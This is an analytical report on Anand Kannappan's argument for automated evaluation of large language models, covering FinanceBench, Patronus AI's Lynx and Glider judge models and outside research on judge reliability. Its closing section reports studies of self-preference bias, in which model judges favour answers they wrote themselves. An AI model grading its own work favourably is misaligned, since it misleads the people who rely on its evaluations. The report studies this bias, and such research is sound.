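# Anand Kannappan's case for automated evaluation of large language models

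## Kannappan's argument that manual checking cannot keep up

Anand Kannappan is the co-founder and chief executive of Patronus AI, which sells software for testing artificial intelligence systems. He has a degree in economics, computer science and statistics from the University of Chicago, according to the Polsky Center's *Anand Kannappan*. He later worked at Meta Reality Labs, Meta's virtual-reality division, on explainability, the study of why a machine-learning model produces a given output. In October 2023, BigDATAwire's *AI Needs a Third-Party Benchmark. Will It Be Patronus AI?* reported that he had founded Patronus that year with Rebecca Qian, who had worked on the robustness and safety of AI products elsewhere at Meta.

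His argument concerns large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce text in response to a prompt. Companies use them to answer customers, summarise documents and search their own files. The output reads fluently whether or not it is right. A hallucination is a false statement by a model, or one that the documents it was given do not support.

The usual way to find out how often a model hallucinates is to have people spot-check it by reading a small sample of its output. Kannappan recommends, and sells, an evaluator model, or judge, which grades another model's output. The general practice is called LLM-as-judge, and people with no commercial interest in it have adopted it for much the same reason he gives. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues describe it as a potential solution to the difficulty of scaling human evaluation, though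 one with many open questions about its biases.

### The four premises

Kannappan makes his case in brief remarks across interviews, press statements and panel discussions. This report reconstructs it as four premises, using its own numbering and wording.

1. LLM errors are common in business use, and they are costly.
2. Manual inspection is too slow, too expensive and too haphazard to find them.
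3. Models can grade output well enough to take over most of that inspection.
4. Grades from a neutral third party give companies justified confidence in what they deploy.

Kannappan told BigDATAwire that his younger brother works in finance for an employer that had banned ChatGPT. In an interview with Amazon Web Services, *How Patronus AI helps enterprises boost their confidence in generative AI*, he described large companies in regulated industries that want to use the technology but fear that a mistake "puts their reputation at risk" or endangers their customers. He does not expect better models to remove the problem, though his company sells error detection and so benefits if errors persist. "Model hallucinations and safety risks are here to stay," he said in SiliconANGLE's *Patronus AI reels in $17M for its AI reliability testing platform* (2024).

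Kannappan criticized manual inspection in Patronus AI's launch statement, calling evaluation up to then "extremely inefficient and unscalable, producing unreliable results" (Patronus AI, 2023). Inefficiency, poor scaling and unreliability are separate claims, and each needs its own evidence. "A lot of companies approached it like a vibe check," he told Fortune three months later, adding, "Just testing by inspection—people just cross their fingers" (Confino, 2023). He also described financial analysts who spent a great deal of time writing prompts and inspecting outputs by hand, "only to discover hallucinations often". He meant this as a criticism of manual checking, but the analysts did find the hallucinations, so the example is better evidence that the practice is inefficient than that it is unreliable.

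Kannappan made his most confident claim that models can do the grading in May 2024, when he told VentureBeat that Patronus catches mistakes in a reliable and scalable way "that manual testing fundamentally cannot". He also conceded that measuring LLMs automatically "is really difficult" because they can produce such a wide range of behaviour. Two months later, the company presented Lynx, its model for detecting hallucinations, as a way to avoid manual annotation, according to SiliconANGLE's *Patronus AI open-sources Lynx, a real-time LLM-based judge of AI hallucinations*.

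Kannappan's advice to buyers is more cautious than his sales language. At a panel in San Francisco in 2024, he told companies to look at their data and to benchmark any AI security tool on their own use case before paying for it. Auth0's *Security Considerations in the Time of AI for Startups*, which reports the remarks, warns that they may be paraphrases. He also mentioned that Patronus hires human annotators to help build its evaluation datasets and train its models, which is normal in the industry. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators (aka LLM-as-Judge)*, a practitioner's survey, says that specially trained evaluators are hard to scale, as human grading is, because both need good labelled data. So the claim that manual checking cannot keep up cannot mean that human judgement is unnecessary. At most, it means that people label some thousands of examples once and a model applies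 what it learned from them to millions.

Kannappan's last premise is about trust. "Right now, people don't really know who to trust," he told BigDATAwire, and he accused open-source model developers of "cherry picking a few results" to claim to be state of the art. Some early customers had begun to call Patronus the "Moody's of AI", after the credit-rating agency. The notes to a podcast with both founders, Founder Real Talk's *AI's Trust Architects* (2024), describe their aim as an enterprise standard for "unbiased, independent evaluations". The host, Glenn Solomon, had led the company's latest investment round.

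### FinanceBench and how often models err

Two months after the launch, Patronus published a test that quantified the first premise. *FinanceBench* (Islam, Kannappan and colleagues, 2023) contains 10,231 questions about publicly traded companies, each with an answer and the passage that supports it. A typical question asks for Boeing's cost of goods sold in the 2022 financial year; the answer, $63,078 million, is in the company's annual report. The test is "open book", meaning that a model may consult the filings. Islam and colleagues meant the questions to be clear-cut and to set a minimum standard.

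They tried 150 of the questions on four LLMs, in 16 configurations that differed mainly in how the model got at the documents. In the most realistic one, the filings of all the companies sat in a single vector store, a database that indexes passages by meaning so that software can fetch the ones closest to a question. In another, each filing had a store to itself. In a third, the researchers put the whole filing, or as much as would fit, into the prompt. As a reference point they also supplied the exact pages that held the answer. These are the main counts, out of 150, from Islam and colleagues:

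| Source of information | Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One store for all filings | GPT-4-Turbo | 29 | 20 | 101 |
| One store for all filings | Llama 2 | 29 | 104 | 17 |
| One store for each filing | GPT-4-Turbo | 75 | 17 | 58 |
| One store for each filing | Llama 2 | 62 | 81 | 7 |
| Long filing in the prompt | Claude 2 | 114 | 32 | 4 |
| Long filing in the prompt | GPT-4-Turbo | 118 | 26 | 6 |
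| Exact pages in the prompt | GPT-4-Turbo | 128 | 22 | 0 |

The abstract leads with the finding that GPT-4-Turbo with a retrieval system "incorrectly answered or refused to answer 81% of questions". Most of these were refusals. The model declined 101 questions, usually a sign that the retrieval system had not supplied the right passage, and answered 20 wrongly. The difference matters to an analyst, because a refusal wastes time but a confident wrong figure may end up in a valuation. But the model attempted only 49 questions, so it got 41% of those wrong. With the long filing in its prompt, GPT-4-Turbo attempted 144 and got 26 wrong, or 18%. This made it far more useful, though it gave slightly more wrong answers in total.

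The scores also depended on details that have little to do with a model's ability. When the researchers put the question before the filing instead of after it, GPT-4-Turbo's success rate in the long-prompt setup fell from 78% to 25%. American filings carry machine-readable tags on their figures, and XBRL International's *Structured data could unlock AI’s potential in finance* (2024) objected that the researchers had bypassed these tags by using PDFs. The objection, which comes from the body behind the tagging standard, is fair but limited, since banks also want models to read deal memos, pitch decks and equity research, as Kannappan pointed out to Confino. In May 2024 VentureBeat wrote that the best model got only 19% right after taking in an entire annual report, but the figure for that setup was 79%.

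These results are now out of date. *AgenticRAG* (Suresh, Mak and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Microsoft, reports that GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered 92% of the 150 questions correctly, and that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored almost exactly the same. Older systems fetch a handful of passages once, while this one lets the model search repeatedly, look for a term inside a document and open the pages around it. In the same paper, traditional retrieval scores 24%, not far above the 2023 result, and supplying the right pages gives a score of 94%. Better searching therefore accounts for most of the improvement.

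The 92% calls for some caution. The collection held 84 documents, compared with 360 in the original shared store, and an LLM judge graded the answers, backed by manual review. Islam and colleagues have also made the 150 questions free to download, so newer models may have been trained on them. A different setup, reported in *FinVerify* (November 2026), did much worse. Direct answering got 45 of 67 FinanceBench questions right (67%), and an LLM judge screening the answers was right about barely half of them.

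Even the better result leaves 12 failures in 150 on a test of minimum competence. Some of the 12 may be disagreements with the answer key, because Islam and colleagues concede that a few of their reference answers depend on an analyst's assumptions. The claim that errors are common still holds for 2026 systems, but the 81% figure is out of date, and the error rate depends heavily on how a company builds the system around the model.

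FinanceBench has no data on whether the errors are costly. Kannappan's evidence that they are comes from what customers tell him. Sales of evaluation tools are weak evidence against him. The Information, which discussed Patronus among other companies, obtained sales figures from several startups in the field and found that corporate customers had been relatively slow to buy the tools. Those customers may have thought errors would cost them little, or they may have built their own checks.

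### Who graded the answers

A member of the research team labelled each of the 2,400 answers, from 16 configurations and 150 questions, by hand as correct, incorrect or a failure to answer. The team discussed complex cases and spot-checked samples from every model. To write the questions, Islam and colleagues recruited 20 annotators with experience in finance. They dropped five over quality, discarded those five annotators' work, and each week checked about 10 to 20% of what each remaining annotator had produced. Based on these reviews, they judge their reference answers to be of high quality.

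Manual review produced Patronus's best early evidence that models make mistakes, and checks on a sample supported its accuracy. This is hard to reconcile with the launch statement's claim that evaluation had been "producing unreliable results", but it is consistent with the claim that evaluation was expensive. Checking 2,400 answers against long financial filings is a lot of work for a single study, and a company that changes its model or prompts every month would have to repeat it every month.

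Confino also asked Vasant Dhar, a professor at New York University's Stern School of Business and the founder of a hedge fund that invests using machine learning, about best practices for testing AI. "I don't know that there are any," Dhar said, adding that people had not put in the time, effort or discipline that a proper scientific evaluation takes. His comments support Kannappan's view that testing in 2023 was haphazard, but not his case for automation, because a disciplined test with human graders would satisfy Dhar just as well, and FinanceBench was more or less such a test.

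Dhar then asked whether a user is willing to accept a machine's errors and their consequences, "just like you do with humans". A bank has to decide that for itself, whatever grading method is used, but it can use an error rate to see what it would be accepting. OpenAI took a stricter position than either man in its reply to Fortune, citing its usage policies, which bar its models from giving financial advice "without a qualified person reviewing the information". That amounts to a human check on every answer of this kind, which becomes impossible as the volume grows.

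### Reading 200 answers out of 100,000

An invented example shows how much of the second premise depends on volume. A company's assistant gives 100,000 answers a day, of which 1,000 (1%) are bad. Reviewers read 200 randomly chosen answers a day and recognise any bad ones they see.

Reviewers who read 200 answers a day from a system with a 1% error rate will find two bad answers on an average day. The standard error, which measures how far a sample estimate typically falls from the true value, is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true error rate and n is the number of answers read. Here it is 0.7 percentage points. On about 98 days in 100, the reviewers will find between zero and five bad answers and estimate an error rate between 0 and 2.5%. This is rough, but precise enough to distinguish a system that fails 1% of the time from one that fails 10% of the time. A week of these samples contains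 1,400 answers and reduces the standard error to less than 0.3 points.

The formula does not include traffic volume. If the assistant grew to ten million answers a day, a sample of 200 would still estimate its error rate about as well as before. Total volume matters only when the sample is a sizeable share of it, and then the estimate becomes more precise. "Unscalable" is therefore the wrong word for manual checking when the goal is to measure a system's average quality. Patronus relied on the same arithmetic when it used 150 questions to represent a set of 10,231.

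If the reviewers find nothing wrong in 200 answers, the true error rate could still be about 1.5%, which at this volume is 1,500 bad answers a day. A system with that error rate would produce a clean sample about one day in twenty (0.985^200 ≈ 0.05). With the example's true rate of 1%, the reviewers would find no errors on about 13% of days. Anyone who concludes from a clean sample that everything is fine has done what Kannappan calls a vibe check.

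The formula also does not help reviewers who choose what to read, because it assumes a random sample. Kannappan's criticism therefore applies to people who try a few prompts of their own and look at the outputs. But they could fix this without a judge model by drawing a random sample and scoring it with a rubric, meaning written criteria and a scale for assigning scores.

However, the reviewers find only two of the day's 1,000 bad answers. Rare, serious failures are even harder to find. If one answer in 10,000 contains, say, illegal investment advice, there are ten such answers a day, and the daily sample has about a 2% chance of including any of them. The first would take about 50 days, on average, to turn up. An average can also hide problems in one product line. A line with 1% of the traffic contributes two answers to the sample, too few to judge its quality. The company can draw extra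 answers from a product line it already worries about, but it cannot target a failure nobody has thought of.

Finding all 1,000 means reading all 100,000. At a minute each, this takes 1,667 hours a day, the work of more than 200 people on eight-hour shifts, and costs $50,000 at an assumed wage of $30 an hour. VentureBeat reported that Patronus's prices in October 2024 started at $10 per 1,000 checks for its smaller evaluators and $20 for the larger ones, so checking every answer once automatically would have cost $1,000 to $2,000 a day. Reviewers who read answers a day later also cannot stop any of them from reaching a customer. Only a guardrail, a check that runs while the system is in use and can block or flag an output, can do that, and few customers will wait for a person to read their answer first.

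Reading time per item also matters, and on this Kannappan has a stronger point than he had in 2023. SiliconANGLE (2025) quotes him on developers who "spend hours tracing through agent workflows" to find the early decision that caused a later error. An agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps with software tools, and the record of one task can be very long. If a reviewer needs an hour per record, a sample of 200 takes 200 hours, so even the average error rate takes a long time to estimate by hand.

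For ordinary question-answering, only a narrower version of his second premise holds. People who read samples can measure how well a high-volume system performs, but they cannot find most of its individual failures or stop them in time. Carefully reading 200 answers, or a few thousand, is enough for a company to decide whether its assistant is good enough to launch. To catch the specific answer that misleads a customer, the company needs an automated evaluator that judges single answers correctly, which is much harder than getting the average right.

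## Lynx and Glider: how Patronus's evaluator models work and how they scored

Patronus released two evaluator models in 2024, and Kannappan co-authored the paper on each. Lynx, released in July, checks whether an answer agrees with the documents supplied with it. Glider, released in December, can grade any text against a criterion the user writes. Most of the published scores for both models come from Patronus, but two papers linked to competitors allow a partial check.

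### Lynx

Lynx receives a question, a document and an answer, and returns its reasons followed by a verdict of PASS or FAIL. In *Lynx*, Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues (2024) count an answer as a hallucination if the document does not support it, regardless of whether the document is true or even relevant. If a search system fetches a 2021 filing for a question about 2022 and the assistant copies the figure correctly, Lynx should pass the answer. This gap matters for a financial firm because poor retrieval caused much of the trouble in FinanceBench.

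The researchers started with Llama 3, an LLM that Meta lets anyone download, in versions with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). They trained it on 2,400 examples from four existing datasets. In half of these, OpenAI's GPT-4o altered a correct answer slightly, so that it still sounded right but no longer matched the document. GPT-4o also wrote the explanations that Lynx learned to imitate, although Patronus called GPT-4 and other proprietary judges "unreliable, costly and hard to scale" in *Lynx v2.0 is an 8B State-of-the-Art RAG hallucination detection model*.

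Ravi and colleagues tested Lynx on HaluBench, a set of 15,000 examples they assembled from six datasets. The larger Lynx model averaged 87.4% accuracy across the six, compared with 86.5% for GPT-4o. A lead of less than a point means little, because annotators who checked 200 of the labels disagreed with about 6% of them. Ravi and colleagues write that Lynx did best on every task, but their results table shows GPT-4o ahead on FinanceBench (85.3% to 81.4%) and RAGTruth (84.3% to 80.2%).

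The RAGTruth result is more worrying. Its hallucinations are mistakes that LLMs made in ordinary use, whereas most of those in HaluBench are errors a model was asked to produce. Only 160 of the 900 RAGTruth answers contain a hallucination, so a judge that passed everything would be right 82% of the time, more often than Lynx. Lynx may still have caught many of the 160 while also raising false alarms, which can't be determined from accuracy alone. But Llama 3 scored 83.8% before Patronus trained it, so the training made it slightly worse on this dataset. Ravi and colleagues noticed the drop, added 2,000 RAGTruth examples to the training data and got 85.8%.

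In the launch statement from Patronus AI (2024), Kannappan called Lynx "the most powerful LLM-as-a-judge". *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* (2025), an outside comparison eight months later, was less favourable. It covers tools that catch wrong answers in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a model answers from documents fetched by a search system. Lynx had scores on two datasets and was not among the best methods on either. The paper also reports labelling errors in parts of HaluBench. Cleanlab, which owns the code for the comparison, sells a competing detector that did well in it.

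### How Patronus built Glider

Lynx can judge a text on only one criterion. In *GLIDER* (2024), Deshpande, Ravi and colleagues set out to build a judge that would accept any criterion and still be small enough to run as a guardrail. They started with Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini because it reasoned well for its size. It has 3.8 billion parameters, about an eighteenth as many as the larger Lynx.

Training Glider required many examples of good grading, and Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model from Meta, wrote most of them. The researchers listed 183 criteria, such as fluency and completeness, and 685 domains, from dentistry to marine biology. For each example, a script picked a criterion, a domain, a length, a scale (0 to 1, 1 to 3, or 1 to 5) and the score that the text should receive. Llama then wrote a rubric, along with a text meant to deserve that score and reasons for the score. It also added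 a wrong score with plausible but mistaken reasons.

The grade came before the text, so whether a passage deserved a 2 rather than a 3 depended on how well Llama had followed its instructions. The researchers then passed every example through Llama again, telling it to act as an experienced data curator and correct any bad scores or reasons. This check is limited because a model that misunderstands a criterion when it writes an example may well misunderstand it again when it reviews one.

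People then reviewed the data and removed 18,258 examples, or 14.6% of the total. The faults that Deshpande and colleagues list are mostly matters of form, such as duplicates, scores that were not whole numbers, and stray formatting in the rubric, so the figure does not show how many grades were wrong. In a separate check of 100 examples, three annotators judged the supplied score the most appropriate one in 87% of cases and the rubric unambiguous in 88%. About one in eight of the grades Glider learned from was therefore questionable. The researchers also added about 11,000 examples from eight existing datasets, some of which people had annotated.

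Training had two stages and took about five hours on eight high-end Nvidia chips. In the first stage, Phi-3.5-mini learned to reproduce the good judgments in the data. The researchers limited this stage to one pass through the data so that the model would not memorise the examples or lose existing abilities.

The second stage also used the bad judgments. For each text, the model was given a chosen judgment and a rejected one, each with its score and reasons. Training adjusted the parameters to make the chosen judgment more probable and the rejected one less probable than they had been after the first stage. An extra term favored keeping the chosen judgment likely, because a model can otherwise widen the gap between the two just by making the rejected judgment very unlikely. Deshpande and colleagues picked this variant, APO-zero, because earlier work had found that it handles noisy data better,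 and they knew their data was noisy.

### One grading, step by step

A user gives Glider the text, a pass criterion and a rubric. Labels mark the parts of the text, so that the criterion can refer to them. In an example from the paper, the parts are:

- a context, which states wrongly that George RR Martin wrote the Harry Potter series;
- a user's question, which asks who wrote the series;
- a model's output, which names JK Rowling.

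The criterion is whether the output faithfully follows the information in the context. Under the rubric, an output scores 0 if it is not faithful and 1 if it is completely faithful.

Glider first writes its reasons as bullet points. Here it writes that the output contradicts the context, and that the context "incorrectly attributes" the books to Martin. It then lists the phrases that mattered most, "JK Rowling" and "George RR Martin", and finally gives a score. Under this rubric, an unfaithful output gets a 0.

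So Glider correctly gives a true answer a score of 0, because the criterion was faithfulness, not truth. This suits a bank that wants its assistant to stick to the bank's own documents, but a company that wants its customers to hear the truth would have to write a different criterion. It couldn't tell from the score of 0 that it had written the wrong one.

### Correlation with human scores

Deshpande and colleagues tested Glider on pointwise grading, where a judge scores one answer on a scale, and pairwise grading, where it chooses the better of two answers.

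For pointwise grading they report the Pearson correlation between the judge's scores and human scores for the same texts. If x is the judge's score for a text, y is the human score, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages, then

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²)

The result is 1 if the two sets of scores rise and fall together in a perfect straight line, 0 if there is no such relationship, and −1 if one falls as the other rises. It does not measure whether the scores are the same, so if people give four answers 1, 2, 3 and 4 and a judge gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is still 1. That judge would rank answers well, but as a guardrail with a fixed pass mark it would let too many through.

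The pointwise average covers seven sets of scores. Three come from separate tests, including FLASK and BiGGen Bench, which have a specific rubric for each task. The other four are ratings of news summaries for relevance, consistency, coherence and fluency. For pairwise grading the paper uses F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both false alarms and misses. These are the main results from Deshpande and colleagues:

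| Judge | FLASK | BiGGen Bench | Pointwise average (correlation) | Pairwise average (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.592 | 0.592 | 0.582 | 0.814 |
| GPT-4o | 0.610 | 0.614 | 0.548 | 0.843 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.572 | 0.580 | 0.536 | 0.802 |
| Glider | 0.615 | 0.604 | 0.534 | 0.776 |
| Glider without highlights | 0.570 | 0.490 | 0.480 | 0.754 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.565 | 0.231 | 0.452 | 0.784 |
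| Phi-3.5-mini, before training | 0.331 | 0.294 | 0.328 | 0.614 |

Training raised Phi-3.5-mini's average correlation from 0.328 to 0.534, almost the same as that of Llama-3.1-70B, which had generated most of the training data. Having the model list the important phrases before giving a score also seems to have helped, since the version without highlights reached only 0.480. Although most of its training data was in English, Glider did slightly better than Llama-3.1-70B on a pairwise test translated into other languages, averaging 0.777 to Llama's 0.755. Its scores ranged from 0.626 in Greek to 0.830 in French.

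The correlations are moderate. At 0.534, a straight-line prediction from the judge's scores accounts for about 29% (0.534²) of the variation in the human scores. GPT-4o did barely better, and no judge could reach 1 because people also disagree with one another on such tasks. All the models in the table date from 2024, and newer ones have long since replaced them.

Glider and GPT-4o tied on FLASK, since Glider's lead of 0.005 was smaller than the stated error of 0.01 on its own score. The paper's abstract still highlights the result as a win for Glider, and the headline of VentureBeat's *Small model, big impact* said that Glider "outperforms GPT-4 in key AI evaluation tasks".

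### The claim to beat GPT-4o-mini

In its launch statement, Patronus AI (2024) made the narrower claim that Glider was "the smallest model to outperform GPT-4o-mini used as an evaluator". GPT-4o-mini was OpenAI's cheap model at the time and was often used as a judge. SiliconANGLE's *Patronus AI releases Glider* (2024) repeated the claim and attributed it to the company.

Patronus's own paper contradicts the company on pairwise grading, where GPT-4o-mini scored 0.784 and Glider 0.776. Glider came that close only because of LiveBench, which tests whether answers follow explicit instructions. It scored 0.654 there, against 0.481 for GPT-4o-mini. On MT-Bench, a set of human preferences between chatbot answers, Glider scored 0.628 and GPT-4o-mini 0.786.

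On pointwise grading, the published averages support the claim, 0.534 to 0.452, but much of the gap comes from GPT-4o-mini's score of 0.231 on BiGGen Bench. That score looks odd because it puts GPT-4o-mini below Phi-3.5-mini, which had no training as a judge, and far below GPT-4o. Atla, a company with its own judge model, ran the same version of GPT-4o-mini on two of the same tests. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025) reports 0.605 on BiGGen Bench, compared with Patronus's 0.231, and 0.615 on FLASK, compared with Patronus's 0.565.

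If Atla's two figures replace Patronus's, GPT-4o-mini's average rises to 0.512 and Glider's lead shrinks from 0.082 to 0.022. Atla was a competitor, but it had no reason to inflate GPT-4o-mini's scores, since GPT-4o-mini beat Atla's own model on both tests. The two companies may have worded their prompts differently, and neither figure is certain. Glider was probably about as good a judge as GPT-4o-mini. That was a respectable result for a model small enough to run on a single graphics card, but the launch statement exaggerated it.

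### What "91.3% human agreement" measures

According to the abstract, Glider's scores are "highly correlated with human judgments, with 91.3% human agreement". The agreement figure is much higher than the correlation of 0.534 because the two numbers measure different things.

For the higher figure, three annotators rated 100 of Glider's outputs yes or no on three points. They found the reasoning correct in 91.8% of cases, the highlighted phrases relevant in 90.5% and the score correct in 91.7%. The average of all three is 91.3%, although the abstract presents that figure as a measure of the scores. If the paper's description of its other human study also applies to this one, annotators qualified as experts by having a bachelor's degree or by having completed at least 25 annotations.

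It also matters whether the annotators saw Glider's grade before giving their opinion. Someone who reads an answer along with a score of 4 and three sensible reasons for it may well accept the 4, even if they would have given a 3 on their own. Deshpande and colleagues refer readers to an appendix for details of the study, but the appendix describes the check on the training data, in which annotators saw each score and said whether it was the most appropriate one. Deshpande and colleagues do not say whether the annotators who rated Glider's outputs worked in the same way. Those annotators must have seen Glider's reasons and highlights in order to rate them, so independent scoring would have needed a separate step, and the paper describes no such step.

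The annotators agreed with one another, with a reported Krippendorff's alpha of 0.838, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But all three had seen the same suggested grade, which could easily have led them to agree.

Even if the 91.7% accuracy figure is right, a guardrail that accurate would misgrade about 8,300 answers a day in the earlier example, where an assistant gives 100,000 answers a day and 1,000 of them are bad. Most of these errors would be false alarms about good answers. The 91.7% figure also has a standard error of nearly three percentage points because it comes from a sample of 100.

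### Limits that the paper admits

Deshpande and colleagues are more careful when discussing failures than in their abstract. They did not test how well Glider handles altered data or confusing context, though elsewhere in the paper they call it robust to distractions, based on initial tests illustrated by the Harry Potter case. They also warn that it sometimes highlights words from the instructions instead of the text under review, and that it may have inherited weaknesses from Phi-3.5-mini and biases from Llama's examples.

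Vague criteria are a more practical problem. In one case, the text was a Turkish question about whether a medicine is given to children under 11, and the criterion required that it contain no misinformation. The question made no claim, so it was unlikely to misinform anyone, but Glider's evaluation criticized the age limit for lacking evidence. The criterion did not cover neutral texts, and Glider did not infer that it should leave them alone.

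The researchers advise users to start with a simple criterion, study the failures and keep adding detail, since too much detail is "always better" than too little. This is sensible, but somebody has to read many graded answers before the judge is fit for use, and Kannappan wants to spare people that work.

Glider is also limited in how much text it can process at once. Patronus AI's *GLIDER*, the model's technical description, gives a maximum of 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words) and reports tests up to 12,000. An annual report is many times longer, so Glider can check a financial answer only against passages that another system has already selected.

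### Kannappan's reasons for a small judge

Kannappan gave cost, speed, privacy and explanation as his reasons for preferring a model of this size. Cost and speed matter when the model is used as a guardrail, because it reads every answer and so adds its price and delay to every reply. "You need latency [the wait for a response] to be as low as possible," he told VentureBeat.

The paper has no figures on cost, but the hardware gives some idea. Ravi and colleagues ran the 70-billion-parameter Lynx on eight data-centre chips in their tests. Glider's files take up about 15 gigabytes and fit on one good graphics card. Patronus advertised a one-second response time on its own platform, and Kannappan said the model usually took less, "especially when used through our product".

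Privacy, however, is a reason to run the model outside Patronus's platform. Darshan Deshpande, who led the project, told VentureBeat that customers want a model on their own machines "because they can't send their private data to OpenAI or Anthropic". Customers who use Glider through Patronus's platform get the advertised speed but still send their data to another company. If they run it in-house to avoid this, the speed depends on their own equipment.

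Explanation is the reason with the most direct support. Unlike a bare score of 2 out of 5, a highlighted phrase shows a developer where to look for the fault, and the annotators found most of the highlights relevant. If highlights reduce the time a person spends on each flagged answer, they help with the bottleneck Kannappan complains of. Deshpande and colleagues did not measure that time, and whether the stated reasons actually produced the score is a separate question.

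Kannappan also said in the launch statement that an "open-source approach" would let organisations deploy guardrails without giving up privacy. But Patronus AI's *glider* page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, lists the model under CC BY-NC 4.0, a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use. Anyone can download and study Glider, but under the usual definition, open-source software must also allow commercial use. A bank that wanted to use Glider in a paid service would have needed separate terms from Patronus. According to *GLIDER*, a notice in Patronus AI's online documentation, the company has since retired Glider as a product and no longer offers the evaluation platform.

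## How far a grade given by a model can be trusted

Kannappan responds to doubts about judges by building better ones. In the Glider paper, Deshpande, Kannappan and their colleagues concede that closed general-purpose models are easier to use and perform better, but object that they are opaque and unsuitable for private data. They write that judges other researchers had trained for evaluation were "too large and expensive" to run as guardrails, and that these judges' explanations didn't let users tell whether the answer was bad or the judge had reasoned badly. Patronus built Glider to solve these problems.

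Whether the grades are right is a separate matter, and most of the useful evidence on it comes from researchers outside Patronus.

### Agreement with people

Developers often vouch for a judge by reporting how often it agrees with people. But two graders who guess will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases in which the graders agree, and p_e is the share expected by chance, given how often each grader uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. With two equally common labels, chance agreement is 50%, so a judge that agrees with people 85% of the time has a kappa of (0.85 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.70.

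Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, calculated kappa for 21 model judges from nine providers, using three benchmarks and about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, the judges agreed with people on 79 to 85% of pairs, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues equate 85% agreement with a kappa of about 0.48 and attribute the gap to agreement expected by chance.

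Chance agreement cannot explain a kappa that low. MT-Bench has three labels (the first answer is better, the second is better, or they tie). If all three are equally common, random guesses agree a third of the time, and 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.775. Ties are a more likely explanation. The agreement figure leaves out every pair that people called a tie, while kappa apparently includes them. If people called a fifth of the pairs ties and the judge called none, 85% agreement on the other pairs would be 68% agreement overall. Chance would produce 40%, so kappa would be 0.47.

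Much of the gap therefore probably comes from judges that pick a winner where people saw a tie. That is a real disagreement, but a milder one than picking the wrong winner. On RewardBench, which has no ties, the best judge's 95.6% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.898, close to what the formula predicts. Raw agreement makes judges look better than they are, but by less than the MT-Bench figures suggest.

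JudgeBench separates good judges from bad ones much more clearly. Its 350 pairs, in areas such as mathematics and coding, have labels based on objective correctness instead of taste. These are some of the results from Norman and colleagues; the last two columns are for MT-Bench:

| Judge | Kappa, MT-Bench | Kappa, JudgeBench | Agreement with itself on repeat runs | Position bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
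| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 | 0.875 | 0.958 | 0.004 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 0.441 | 0.687 | 0.947 | 0.037 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.437 | 0.578 | 0.988 | 0.125 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.396 | 0.325 | 0.959 | 0.047 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.406 | 0.289 | 0.992 | 0.192 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 | 0.283 | 0.954 | 0.057 |

Stronger models have been much better judges of questions with a right answer. GPT-4o-mini, the 2024 model that Patronus chose as its point of comparison, was right on 68% of the JudgeBench pairs, and Claude Opus 4.6 was right on 96%. Judging matters of taste well does not guarantee judging correctness well. Llama 3.3 70B, a later relative of the model that wrote most of Glider's training data, ranked fifth on MT-Bench, which tests taste, but twentieth on JudgeBench.

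All 21 judges were general-purpose models, so Glider was not tested. If it is about as good as GPT-4o-mini, as its published scores suggest, a bank that cares about accuracy should now prefer a strong general model. Cost is still some reason to use a small judge, since Opus 4.6 cost $5 per million input tokens and GPT-4o-mini $0.15. But GPT-oss 120B, which anyone can download, also cost $0.15 and did far better than GPT-4o-mini. A bank with enough hardware could run it in-house, which would also address the privacy objection.

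### Position and length

Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent judge in the study, giving almost exactly the same verdicts when Norman and colleagues ran it again. But it was also the most affected by position bias, the tendency to prefer an answer because of where it appears. The researchers showed each pair of answers in both orders, so an unbiased judge would pick the first position half the time. Qwen differed from that rate by 19 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Flash by 12.5. On JudgeBench, swapping the answers changed Qwen's verdict in 37% of cases. A company that tested only whether its judge was consistent across repeated runs would have rated both models highly.

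Position bias is easy to detect, and several judges hardly have it. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by only 0.2 points. It also matters less for guardrails, which usually grade one answer at a time, than for a company that compares two models before choosing one.

Length was a smaller problem. Researchers had often found that judges preferred long answers, but in this study the correlation between a judge's verdict and the difference in length was below 0.011 for all 21 models. Norman and colleagues used a single rubric and warn against generalising from it. The correlation also does not hold quality constant. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) controlled for quality by padding one of two summaries with redundant text. With a simple prompt, the padding moved between 4 and 11% of verdicts towards the longer summary. All five of their judges were small, with 7 to 9 billion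 parameters, so the bias may persist mainly in models that companies can afford to run on every answer.

### Self-preference

A judge may also favour answers it wrote itself. This is hard to measure, because a strong model's own answers may really be better. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to compare only answers of equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 questions, and two others, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer out of 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than a quarter of a point.

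Each of the 20 models then judged pairs that included its own answer, in both orders. The researchers counted how often it chose its own answer both times. They subtracted how often it chose a pre-selected answer both times when other models had written both answers.

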